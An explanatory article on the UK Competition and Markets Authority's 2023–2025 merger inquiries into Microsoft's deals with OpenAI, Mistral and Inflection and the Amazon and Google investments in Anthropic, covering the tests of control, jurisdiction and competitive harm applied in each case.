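# The CMA's merger inquiries into Microsoft–OpenAI, Microsoft–Inflection and the Amazon and Google investments in Anthropic

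## The UK merger test and the start of the AI inquiries, December 2023 to May 2024

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's competition regulator, reviews mergers and can block them or attach conditions if they would substantially lessen competition in a UK market. Between December 2023 and March 2025 it examined five deals between large technology companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI): Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, Microsoft's hiring of the team at Inflection AI, and the investments of Amazon and Google in Anthropic.

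None of the five cases involved one company buying another outright. The larger company invested money, signed contracts for computing capacity, obtained rights to use or sell the smaller company's models, or, in Inflection's case, recruited its staff. Gemmell (2024) reported in *Microsoft partnership with France's Mistral AI won't face British antitrust probe* that regulators in Brussels saw no need to formally investigate the OpenAI partnership because it fell short of their definition of a takeover. The British test is wider because the lowest level of control it covers is well below ownership.

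### When a deal is a merger in law

The CMA has power only over a "relevant merger situation" under the Enterprise Act 2002. It listed the three criteria for one in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2023), when it asked for views on OpenAI.

The first is that two or more enterprises cease to be distinct, or will do so under arrangements in progress or in contemplation. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, so it need not be a company. Two enterprises cease to be distinct when they come under common ownership or common control.

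A deal can meet the second criterion, size, in either of two ways. Under the turnover test, the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million in the 2024 cases (the figure rose in 2025). Under the share of supply test, the parties must together supply or acquire at least 25% of some description of goods or services in the UK, and the deal must add to that share. Because the goods or services may be "of any description", a deal involving a young company with small UK sales can still qualify.

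The third criterion is a time limit. If the deal has already gone through, the CMA has four months from completion to refer it for an in-depth inquiry. If the companies completed the deal in private, the four months start when the material facts become public or reach the CMA, whichever happens first. The CMA can extend the deadline in certain circumstances.

Most of the argument in the AI cases was about the first criterion, which depends on control. UK law has three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which White, in *CMA invites comments on Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, describes as more than 50% of the voting rights. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy without a controlling interest. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect policy materially without determining it, for example by vetoing a proposal. "Policy" here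 means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategic direction. A move from one level to the next can itself be a merger, even if the two companies have been close for years. The OpenAI case depended entirely on this rule, as the CMA's eventual decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), shows.

Material influence can arise in several ways. A shareholder may have enough votes to block a special resolution, and less than 25% may be enough if few others vote. Influence may also come from board seats, a supply contract, consultancy services or a debt. The CMA gives the example of a lender who could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company dropped a plan. The CMA considers all of these factors together, along with how the relationship works in practice, and accepts that no "bright line" separates material influence from de facto control.

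### How an inquiry runs

Companies do not have to notify the CMA of a merger, so the CMA has a mergers intelligence function to look for deals that were not notified. The CMA's mergers intelligence committee considers more than 1,000 transactions a year, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The CMA opens an investigation when it sees a reasonable chance that a deal is a relevant merger situation and would harm competition enough to warrant an in-depth inquiry.

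A long informal stage called pre-notification follows, in which the CMA gathers the material it will need. During this stage it may publish an invitation to comment. This does not start the formal review or mean that the CMA has jurisdiction, as Silicon UK's *UK CMA Seeks Feedback On Microsoft, Amazon AI Partnerships* pointed out when several invitations appeared at once. The CMA launches phase 1 later and has 40 working days to complete it. If serious concerns remain at the end and the companies offer no adequate remedy, the case goes on to phase 2, the in-depth inquiry, which none of the AI deals reached.

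At phase 1 the CMA asks whether it "is or may be the case" that a merger has taken place and that it harms competition. Because of the word "may", the CMA does not yet have to show that either is more likely than not. A phase 1 decision that no merger exists therefore means the CMA has concluded that the evidence does not meet even this low standard.

This explains why the formal inquiries were so short. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the public record of the case, lists the invitation to comment on 8 December 2023, the start of the formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and the decision on 5 March 2025. The one-day inquiry came at the end of fifteen months' work. The formal inquiry in the Mistral case also lasted one day, from 16 to 17 May 2024.

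The CMA clears a deal when it has jurisdiction and finds no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. When it lacks jurisdiction, it finds that the deal does not qualify and reaches no conclusion on competition. The CMA wrote in the OpenAI decision that this was not a finding "that no competition concerns arise". Press reports often describe both outcomes as clearances, but of the five AI deals, the CMA cleared only Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection.

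### Why partnerships worried the CMA

The CMA began studying the AI industry before it looked at any particular deal. In May 2023 it launched a review of foundation models, which the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) defined as large-scale models that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Developers need compute, meaning specialised computing capacity on a very large scale, to train and run these models. In its first report, in September 2023, the CMA saw many benefits in the technology but feared that a handful of firms could use it to gain or entrench market power. Morgan Lewis' *UK Competition and Markets Authority Releases Initial AI Foundation Models Report* (2023), published by the law firm, noted that smaller developers might suffer if they had neither the resources nor the partnerships to build larger models.

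The CMA had become more worried by 11 April 2024, when its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in Washington, "We have real concerns." The same day, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024) named three risks to competition. Firms that control inputs such as compute might restrict access to them. Firms with strong positions in consumer or business markets might distort the choice of AI services in those markets. Partnerships among the leading companies might reinforce their existing market power. The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip supplier Nvidia.

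A developer with no data centres of its own has to get compute from somewhere, and the CMA accepted that a partnership might be essential to an independent developer's success. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), which followed on 16 April, added that partnerships could help developers bring models to market faster and more widely. The danger was that an established company might use the same arrangement to stifle a future rival. The CMA also suspected that some deals "may have been structured" to avoid merger control. It proposed to examine more of them, partly to work out which kinds the existing rules covered. It said it would worry most where a partner already had power over a critical input or a downstream market, where the models were highly capable, and where one side gained influence over the other's development or deployment.

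### The OpenAI inquiry

The CMA was already examining the largest of these partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021, which the CMA has kept confidential, and $10 billion in January 2023. This brought its total to $13 billion and made it OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

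The CMA had already decided twice not to investigate the partnership. In 2019 its mergers intelligence staff saw no reason to, because the sector was at an early stage and OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent them a briefing note on the new agreement. They again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new terms, including an extra $10 billion of investment, did not change that. By then it was far too late to challenge the original acquisition of influence, so the CMA could have a case only if Microsoft's influence rose to de facto control.

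Such a step seemed possible after five days in November 2023. OpenAI was then a business controlled by a non-profit with a six-member board. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, without warning Microsoft. On the evening of the 19th Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead a new AI research laboratory. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and on the morning of the 21st Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI announced Altman's return and the replacement of most of the board. Microsoft also gained a non-voting position on the board, as Fortune (2023) reported.

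Microsoft had no right to appoint a director to OpenAI's board, but it had played a "potentially important role" in reinstating OpenAI's chief executive. The CMA thought there was a reasonable chance that Microsoft's control over OpenAI had grown, though it eventually decided that Microsoft had not reached de facto control. Its theory of harm was that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models in cloud services and office software, where Microsoft was already strong. The CMA invited comments on 8 December 2023.

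Civil society groups supported the inquiry. In a joint submission published by the freedom-of-expression organisation Article 19 (2024), they noted that the German competition authority had reserved the right to look at the partnership again if Microsoft's influence increased. They argued that the November events appeared to meet that condition.

### Three more deals, and the Mistral decision

On 24 April 2024 the CMA invited comments on three further arrangements: Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, its hiring of former Inflection staff, and Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. Amazon called it "unprecedented" for the CMA to review a collaboration of this type. According to Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft's and Amazon's AI partnerships draw UK watchdog scrutiny* (2024), Amazon stressed that its investment was limited, that it had no director or observer on Anthropic's board, and that Anthropic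 ran its models on several clouds. The civil society coalition, by contrast, described the three deals as "the next wave of roll-ups in the AI industry" in Article 19's *CMA's invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024).

Mistral's case was the first to close, after little more than three weeks. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) sets out the reasoning. Mistral had committed to using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and to offering its main commercial models there. Microsoft had invested €15 million in bonds that would convert into shares at a future funding round. The two companies might also collaborate on research.

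Microsoft's investment would leave it with less than 1% of Mistral, which was valued at about $2 billion, and gave it no board seat or special veto. Nvidia had put more into the same €120 million bond issue. The CMA could have ended its inquiry on these facts if shareholding had been the only route to material influence.

The CMA also reasoned that an agreement to supply compute may confer material influence if it makes the developer dependent on the supplier in a way that lets the supplier materially influence the developer's commercial policy. The same applies to an agreement to distribute the developer's models. The CMA would look for exclusivity that locks the developer in, and for terms that limit its commercial freedom, such as restrictions on how it exploits its own intellectual property.

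On 17 May 2024, the CMA found that Microsoft's partnership with Mistral did not qualify for review. Azure accounted for a "relatively modest proportion" of the compute Mistral had under contract, and most of Mistral's compute would come from elsewhere for nearly all of the agreement's term. Mistral's models were also available through Amazon, through the data company Snowflake and on its own platform. Neither agreement required Mistral to get Microsoft's consent for its decisions, and the possible research work was also unlikely to give Microsoft influence.

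Microsoft was pleased with the result, but the reasoning worried others. Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, called the dependency test so vague and broad that it cast suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer. One critic he quoted asked what limited the test, and whether it would cover Netflix's use of Amazon's cloud or Qualcomm's sale of chips to Apple. Hirst cited two earlier British cases, one involving a dairy company in 2006 and the other Amazon's stake in the delivery company Deliveroo in 2019, in which the investor had held about 15% of the shares and a board seat. He feared that the new approach would scare off investors and burden start-ups that had no staff to deal with regulators. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group, told Gemmell that the Mistral inquiry had been "a real reach".

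The CMA's general merger guidance already listed supply relationships and financial dependency as possible sources of influence, and the CMA had also taken Amazon's cloud services into account in the Deliveroo case. Dependence alone does not meet the test. Netflix, for example, may depend heavily on Amazon's servers, but that would count only if Amazon could use the dependence to steer Netflix's commercial decisions. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, described the decision as probably the first in a series of precedents that would clarify how far the CMA's jurisdiction reached.

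Hirst also wondered how the CMA could have thought such a small investment had a "reasonable chance" of warranting an in-depth inquiry, when both companies had answered questions before the case became public. The footnotes to the decision provide a partial defence. The CMA had the facts about shares and votes by mid-April, but the harder point was where Mistral got its compute. The CMA settled that with a reply to a second set of questions, dated 30 April, six days after it had gone public with its invitation to comment.

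The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss, although the concept of material influence was already vague before the AI cases. When the CMA proposed clearer guidance in 2025, Willkie's *The revolution will be consulted upon beforehand* (2025) still found the criteria "broad and subjective", and another law firm, Clifford Chance, objected that the draft did not specify when a holding below 15% could confer influence. In Mistral's case the CMA made matters worse by redacting the most useful number, Azure's share of Mistral's compute, at the companies' request. The published decision describes the share only as modest, so a developer that buys half its compute from an investor cannot tell whether the CMA would find material influence.

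## Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team: a merger, and cleared, September 2024

In the Mistral case, the CMA asked how much influence Microsoft had gained over another company. In the Inflection case, Microsoft had hired the company's team without buying the company, so the CMA had to decide whether a group of employees could itself be an enterprise. It decided that this group was one, and went on to make the only full competition assessment in the five cases.

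Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the scientist Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company built its own foundation models and used them to run Pi, a free chatbot that it released in May 2023. Inflection presented Pi as a companion with "emotional intelligence" as well as general knowledge. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit.

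### The terms of the deal

Microsoft announced the hiring on 19 March 2024. The CMA's full decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), sets out the job offers and four related agreements. Microsoft made offers to all of Inflection's employees, and almost all of the team moved. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new organisation for consumer AI products, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property (IP), so Inflection could still use the technology and license it to others. Microsoft also paid for a waiver of any claims by Inflection and its shareholders over the recruitment. It enlarged Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. Under a transition services agreement, Microsoft had some of its new recruits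 give Inflection technical support.

The CMA redacted the price, and the commonly cited figure of $650 million comes from press reports. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) attributed it to a person familiar with the matter, who also said that Inflection was using the licence fee to pay some of its investors 1.5 times their investment. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) also relied on an unnamed source. A version of the Bloomberg story in the South China Morning Post, *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, divided the sum into $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the waiver. That breakdown excludes the credit line, which the CMA included in its total, so the CMA's figure may well be different.

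Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy Inflection outright because it had already built Copilot, its own AI assistant, and did not need a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this account "to an extent", but that some pointed to additional motives, which the CMA redacted.

The formal review ran from 16 July to 4 September 2024, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). The CMA had more than the usual four months to act, partly because the companies' failure to comply with formal demands for information paused that period from 9 May to 12 June.

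### When a team is a business

The CMA took its test from a case about SeaFrance, a French state railway subsidiary that ran ferries between Dover and Calais until November 2011. A French court ordered its liquidation in January 2012, and most of the staff lost their jobs. In July the group that runs the Channel Tunnel bought the ships and other assets. It restarted the service in August with crews from a workers' cooperative, and 80% to 90% of the people working on it had worked for SeaFrance. The CMA treated this as the acquisition of an enterprise. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because it thought the dismissals had cut the employees' connection with SeaFrance and the buyers had simply recruited people who were looking for work.

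The UK Supreme Court's *Société Coopérative de Production SeaFrance SA v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2015) restored the CMA's finding. Lord Sumption's judgment distinguished a business from "bare assets", such as equipment or workers that a company could buy or hire separately. British merger control does not cover bare assets, so that companies can grow by acquiring them, even if a rival used them before. Assets count as an enterprise only if they give the buyer more than it could have obtained by acquiring them in the market, and if the extra comes from the old business having used them in combination.

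Sumption wrote that the question turned on "economic continuity", or, put crudely, on whether the whole was still worth more than the sum of its parts. The dismissals had ended the crews' employment with SeaFrance, but not their connection with a business that someone else could run. The railway had promised €25,000 for each former employee a new operator hired to work on the same ships. The UK Supreme Court therefore considered the economic substance of the employees' move rather than its form.

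Everyone involved in the ferry case agreed that the buyers had to have acquired both ships and crews, so the case did not establish that staff alone were enough to be an enterprise. The CMA (2022) went further in its merger guidance two years before the Inflection deal, saying that employees alone might be an enterprise if they and their know-how enabled a particular business activity to continue. It said IP alone was unlikely to be one unless it came with identifiable revenue.

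Inflection had mainly been developing a "personal AI". Foundation models and chatbots quickly become obsolete unless someone keeps improving them, so the existing IP would soon lose its value without people who could develop it. The CMA concluded that the development team was the core of such a business. It found that acquiring Inflection's core team and its know-how "would be sufficient in itself" to amount to acquiring an enterprise, and that the licence reinforced that conclusion. Microsoft had also acquired access to clusters of computers, which the CMA considered as part of the deal but did not need for its finding.

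Elsewhere in the decision, the CMA says more cautiously that a team's know-how "may be sufficient". The difference could matter in a later case. Here, Microsoft also took a licence, so the CMA never had to defend a finding based on the team alone.

The CMA then applied the two parts of the SeaFrance test. It found that Inflection's people arrived with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", which they had developed by working together at Inflection. They could start on Microsoft's products immediately, whereas Microsoft would have had to build a team out of the same number of engineers recruited one by one from different employers. The CMA also found continuity, because the team went on developing consumer AI at Microsoft. Its evidence included papers for Microsoft's board and Suleyman's speech to Inflection's staff on the day of the announcement. It redacted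 nearly every quotation from them, so outsiders cannot check much of this finding.

### Microsoft's objections

Microsoft argued that it had only hired people, each of whom had chosen to resign and accepted an individual offer, and that this was ordinary competition for labour. The CMA replied that the legal route by which the employees moved was not decisive, given that the core of the team had ended up at Microsoft. It also found that the hires were connected, since Microsoft's offers were conditional on the waiver from Inflection and its shareholders.

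Microsoft also pointed out that no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance and that the deal set no minimum number of recruits. Some employees had stayed or gone elsewhere. The CMA answered that a company competing for scarce AI staff would want to hire individuals even if their colleagues refused. Microsoft and Inflection had also made commitments intended to keep the team together, and the vast majority of its members had moved.

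Microsoft said the licence was only meant to protect its new employees from litigation when they used what they knew. The CMA did not need to reject this explanation, because whatever the licence's purpose, it meant that Microsoft had the IP as well as almost all the people who understood it. Inflection needed help from its former employees to get its new ones started.

Microsoft's best argument was that Inflection still had Pi and its IP and could do what it liked with both. In the ferry case, the same ships had returned to the same route, whereas Inflection's former staff now worked on Copilot. Microsoft also argued that Inflection's consumer and business activities were inseparable, since Pi demonstrated the technology and business customers were supposed to pay for it, and that Microsoft had not taken over the combined business.

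The outcome depends on how one describes the activity, because Inflection kept running Pi while most of its development of consumer AI products went to Microsoft. The CMA defined the activity as developing consumer AI products, which the Act allows because an enterprise can be part of a business's activities. What happened to Pi supports that choice. On 26 August Inflection announced limits on free use of the chatbot, to save computing capacity while it built up its business offering, and said it would let users export their data. Microsoft cited the announcement as evidence that Inflection still controlled Pi's future. It did, but it was using that control to give the consumer product lower priority.

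A broad description also means that the continuity part of the test will exclude few group hires, because most teams that move together continue to do something like their old work. The result then depends mostly on the other part, whether the team is worth more together than its members would be separately.

### Counting visits to chatbots

The CMA still had to show that the deal was large enough. Inflection's UK turnover did not meet the £70 million threshold, so the CMA used the share of supply test. It measured UK web visits to chatbots in February 2024, the last full month before the deal. The figures came from SimilarWeb, a company that analyses web traffic, and covered 14 chatbots that Microsoft had selected. The CMA published the figures only as ranges.

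| Chatbot | Share of UK web visits, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% |
| Gemini | 10–20% |
| Character.ai | 5–10% |
| Copilot | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% |
| Nine others | 0–5% each |

ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi together had 60–70% of the visits, above the required 25%, and Pi contributed a small part of that. Copilot and Pi without ChatGPT had at most 10%. On this measure, the deal met the test only because the CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA has wide discretion over what to count and might have found another measure that Microsoft and Inflection met without OpenAI, but it did not put one forward.

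Microsoft objected that the deal had added nothing to its share, because Inflection kept Pi and no users had transferred. The employees had no market share of their own. The CMA replied that visits to Pi just before the deal were the best available indication of the strength of the business that had moved. The increase in Microsoft's share is therefore notional. But if a buyer could avoid the test by leaving the product behind, the test would rarely apply to a hired team, however successful its product had been.

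The data also left out visits through mobile apps and the use of Copilot inside other Microsoft software, and Microsoft said it had chosen the 14 chatbots on an ad hoc basis. The CMA accepted that smaller suppliers were missing but thought them too small to matter. The published ranges support this view, because to bring a 60% share down to 25%, the missing chatbots would have needed 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 in the sample combined, or more than twice as many as ChatGPT. The figures were therefore good enough to establish jurisdiction, but they were a weaker guide to how closely the chatbots competed, and the CMA gave them less weight on that question.

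### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA examined two theories of harm, or ways in which the deal might harm competition. One concerned consumer chatbots and the other foundation models, and the CMA considered both markets to be global. In both, the concern was that if Inflection had been a close rival, Microsoft would no longer risk losing customers to it and could raise prices, lower quality or put less effort into innovation.

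Pi was not a close rival by size, ranking tenth of the 14 chatbots in February 2024 and much smaller than the ninth. Between January and April its visits barely grew and its share stayed about the same, while many competitors grew materially. But the last six weeks of that period came after Inflection had lost its team, so the later figures are weak evidence of how Pi would have done without the deal.

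Suleyman had given a more hopeful account twelve days before the announcement, when he told Axios (*Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users*, 2024) that Pi had 6 million monthly users. He said its user base had been growing by about 10% a week for two months, which would have roughly doubled it. His figures aren't directly comparable with SimilarWeb's, which counted UK visits and missed the app. The CMA obtained monthly user figures for the UK and worldwide, which it redacted, and concluded that Inflection had not been growing relative to its competitors. Even on Suleyman's numbers, Pi was small compared with ChatGPT, which had reached 100 million weekly users the previous November.

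Pi's market position did not match the quality of its technology. Its underlying model performed about as well as many competitors' on standard tests, and Inflection believed that it led the field in emotional intelligence. But Pi could constrain its rivals only if they had some reason to respond to it, and the CMA found little sign that they did. In its documents, Microsoft regularly compared its products with those of other developers but seldom mentioned Inflection. Another company, whose name the CMA redacted, had occasionally described Inflection between late 2022 and mid-2023 as a potential rival in artificial general intelligence, but in later documents it tended to stress how different the two companies were.

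The CMA also questioned competing developers, several of which knew too little about Inflection to assess it. Some expected EQ to become more important, and one called it very important for chatbots, but others were not working on it or ranked it alongside price, speed and accuracy. Nobody had an objective way to measure it. Many competitors said Inflection was not unique in having EQ, and one named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.ai as chatbots that were good at it in different ways. Competitors have little reason to praise a rival's product, but their unfamiliarity with Inflection is still useful evidence, because developers that had never evaluated Pi were unlikely to be changing their own chatbots in response to it.

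The second theory was about the models Inflection hoped to supply to businesses. Inflection had only begun to develop its "AI studio", which would have adapted its models to customers' needs, and its website offered a waiting list. The CMA found very few internal documents about the plans, and in those the business service was secondary to the personal AI. One potential customer had considered testing Inflection's model but thought OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer a comparable personality. Another saw nothing that made Inflection stand out. The CMA acknowledged that EQ might appeal to companies that wanted a customer service chatbot, but did not think it would make Inflection a serious competitor to suppliers with established business products.

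The CMA accepted that Inflection's team was talented, and that Suleyman and Simonyan in particular gave the company an advantage. Good engineers can be very valuable to a new employer even if their last product won few customers, which may explain why Microsoft went to such lengths to hire a team whose products were little threat to it. Both theories of harm were about the loss of Inflection as a competitor. Neither covered the possibility that Microsoft's hiring of so many skilled people at once might make it harder for other developers to compete, although the CMA described expertise as an important input.

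### Was a weak Inflection a fair baseline?

The CMA judges the effect of a merger by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, which it calls the counterfactual. Here it used the conditions before the deal, because nobody had suggested an alternative and it had no evidence for one. At that point Inflection was two years old, had a chatbot less than a year old, and was competing against much larger businesses.

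The CMA assumed that without the deal Inflection would have carried on with its team intact. It can use a different counterfactual if one of the companies would probably have left the market without the merger, most commonly because it was failing financially. Inflection had good reason to worry about money, since Pi was free and Suleyman told Axios that the company was basically always fundraising. Had the CMA assumed that Inflection would fail, there would have been even less competition for the deal to remove, and clearance would have been easier.

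In the other alternative, Inflection would have found new money or a different partner and grown. The CMA's baseline did not rule this out. Under its guidelines, existing conditions include how companies would have continued to develop, and the CMA can object to a merger without showing that a new product would have succeeded. The CMA considered whether Inflection could have become a stronger competitor, but concluded that the company had no strong advantage in innovation and would probably have continued to struggle.

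The evidence that Inflection would have stayed weak was thinner than the evidence about Pi's size. Competitors had no evidence on whether Pi could have improved. Much of the rest came from Microsoft, Suleyman, Inflection and its investors, all of whom had taken part in the deal or stood to gain from it. The CMA said it had tested what they told it, and it also had internal documents from before the deal, but it redacted most of the passages about Inflection's difficulties and plans. The baseline was fair and, if anything, favoured a finding of harm. The forecast is less certain, and outsiders cannot check it from the published text.

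## Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors in Anthropic and OpenAI: found not to qualify, September 2024 to March 2025

The CMA closed its inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic on 27 September 2024, about three weeks after it cleared the Inflection deal. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude foundation models, had taken money and computing capacity from both Amazon and Google, and the CMA examined the two relationships separately. It decided that neither qualified for review, and in March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that Amazon's deal was too small in the UK, that Google had too little influence over Anthropic, and that Microsoft had acquired its influence over OpenAI too long ago for the CMA to challenge it.

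### Amazon and Anthropic: too small to review

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It used convertible notes, which are loans that can convert into shares, in this case non-voting ones. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, became Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic was to use Amazon's own chips to train and run future models. AWS customers could use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, and Amazon could build Claude into its own services. None of these agreements was exclusive.

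Amazon also had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and to raise concerns with them. It disclosed these rights to the CMA on 18 April 2024, six days before the CMA invited comments on the deal. The CMA thought such rights could in principle contribute to material influence, as could supply agreements that made Anthropic dependent on Amazon. Amazon denied throughout that it had material influence. Some reports said the CMA had agreed with Amazon, but the CMA left the question undecided because the deal failed both tests of size.

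Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year was no more than £70 million. For the share of supply test, the CMA collected figures from Amazon, Anthropic and third parties, and tried various descriptions of goods and services and various ways of measuring them. It said it "has not found a basis" on which the companies reached 25%, and did not publish the descriptions it tried. This is surprising, because the test lets the CMA choose almost any description. The most likely explanation is that Amazon's own Titan models added little to Anthropic's position. When the CMA examined the investment by Google, which had its own leading family of models, it thought the test might be met.

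### Google and Anthropic: too little influence

Google's terms were similar to Amazon's. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), dated 19 November, describes purchases of non-voting shares, loans convertible into more such shares, the supply of compute, and an agreement to offer Claude on Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models. The compute and distribution agreements were again non-exclusive. The CMA redacted the sums and the size of Google's stake. Anthropic's turnover was still too low for the deal to qualify, but the CMA considered counting Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude together as two of the world's leading model families. It did not have to decide whether the deal could qualify that way, because it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

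Google could not vote its shares and had no right to a seat on the board. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic told the CMA that to its knowledge no trustee had ever worked for Google. Google had consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and the CMA noted that their interests might not match Google's. The CMA also considered whether Google's expertise might lead other shareholders to follow its advice, but noted that Amazon and several others had expertise too.

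Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. It got compute from Amazon as well as Google, sold its models directly and through Bedrock, and raised money from a range of investors. The agreements did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for its decisions. The CMA also read many internal documents and found a lot of contact between the two companies, mostly technical and about running the compute and distribution agreements. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

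The documents are the best evidence, because they could have revealed influence that no contract mentioned. The argument that other investors limited Google's influence is less convincing. Amazon was the most important counterweight to Google, and the CMA had just declined to decide whether Amazon itself had material influence. Both companies sold cloud services and their own AI models, so on some questions they might have wanted the same thing from Anthropic. But they also competed for cloud customers, so each had a reason to resist if the other tried to steer Anthropic.

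The law firm Weil objected that the CMA had started the Google inquiry too late. The press had widely reported Google's investments and cloud partnership in 2023, but the CMA sent its first enquiry letter in June 2024, well after the four-month limit. In Weil's reading, the CMA avoided the limit by relying on a confidential side letter, which Google and Anthropic first signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024. The CMA learned its contents only during the Amazon inquiry. Weil warned that an undisclosed side agreement might now restart the four-month period for any partnership, however well known.

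The letter contained the consultation rights, which took up a good part of the CMA's analysis, so Weil's further comment that it seemed not to have mattered to the outcome understates its importance. If secret terms could never restart the time limit, companies would have an incentive to leave the most important ones out of their announcements. The CMA did not rule on the time limit in this case, so Weil's question about how much a side letter must add remains open.

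### Microsoft and OpenAI: influence since 2019

The time limit mattered much more in the OpenAI case. The CMA dated Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI to its first investment in 2019, and Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* notes that the period for challenging that had "long since expired". The CMA could have a case only if Microsoft's influence had later increased to de facto control. In May 2024 Microsoft told the CMA it accepted that it had had material influence since 2019. This concession did little to weaken Microsoft's position, because the CMA could no longer challenge influence acquired that long ago.

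Microsoft had few formal powers over OpenAI. Its voting rights covered the usual protections for a financial investor. Agreements from 2019 and 2021 had allowed it to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement left the right out. However, the CMA found from internal documents that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had at times used its position as the largest funder to "exert considerable influence" over commercial policy, though the CMA redacted the details.

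By the end of the inquiry, Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had some visible limits. Microsoft gave up its right to a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board in July 2024, about seven months after getting it. The board grew from four members to ten, most of them independent. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a credit line with a group of banks. Microsoft also put in more money, but OpenAI depended on it less than before.

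Altman's dismissal and return, which had prompted the inquiry, proved weaker evidence of Microsoft's control than it first seemed. The board had dismissed him for reasons unconnected with Microsoft, which had less than an hour's notice before the announcement and hardly any direct contact with the board afterwards. Altman and his executives handled the negotiations, and OpenAI's staff organised the petition that threatened a mass resignation. Altman relayed the proposals for a new board to Microsoft, but Microsoft did not have the decisive say. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

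The staff's threat was credible partly because Microsoft had promised them jobs, and the CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. But that support was not enough by itself. Microsoft also learned of Altman's dismissal only an hour before everyone else, whereas a company able to determine OpenAI's policy would normally have known sooner.

#### Compute and intellectual property

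Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI through compute, because it had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The CMA concluded from internal documents and OpenAI's evidence that this allowed Microsoft to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. Microsoft had taken an action, redacted by the CMA, that affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

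Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI could also build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other businesses build on its models. The CMA thought that the changes had "important limitations" but reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft. It found that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

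Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's IP. OpenAI kept the same rights, and the licence excluded some technology, including any related to artificial general intelligence. Both companies could sell products based on the IP, subject to restrictions that the CMA mostly redacted. Early in the inquiry, the companies described certain consent provisions to the CMA, which then found "numerous instances" in their documents that apparently did not match that description.

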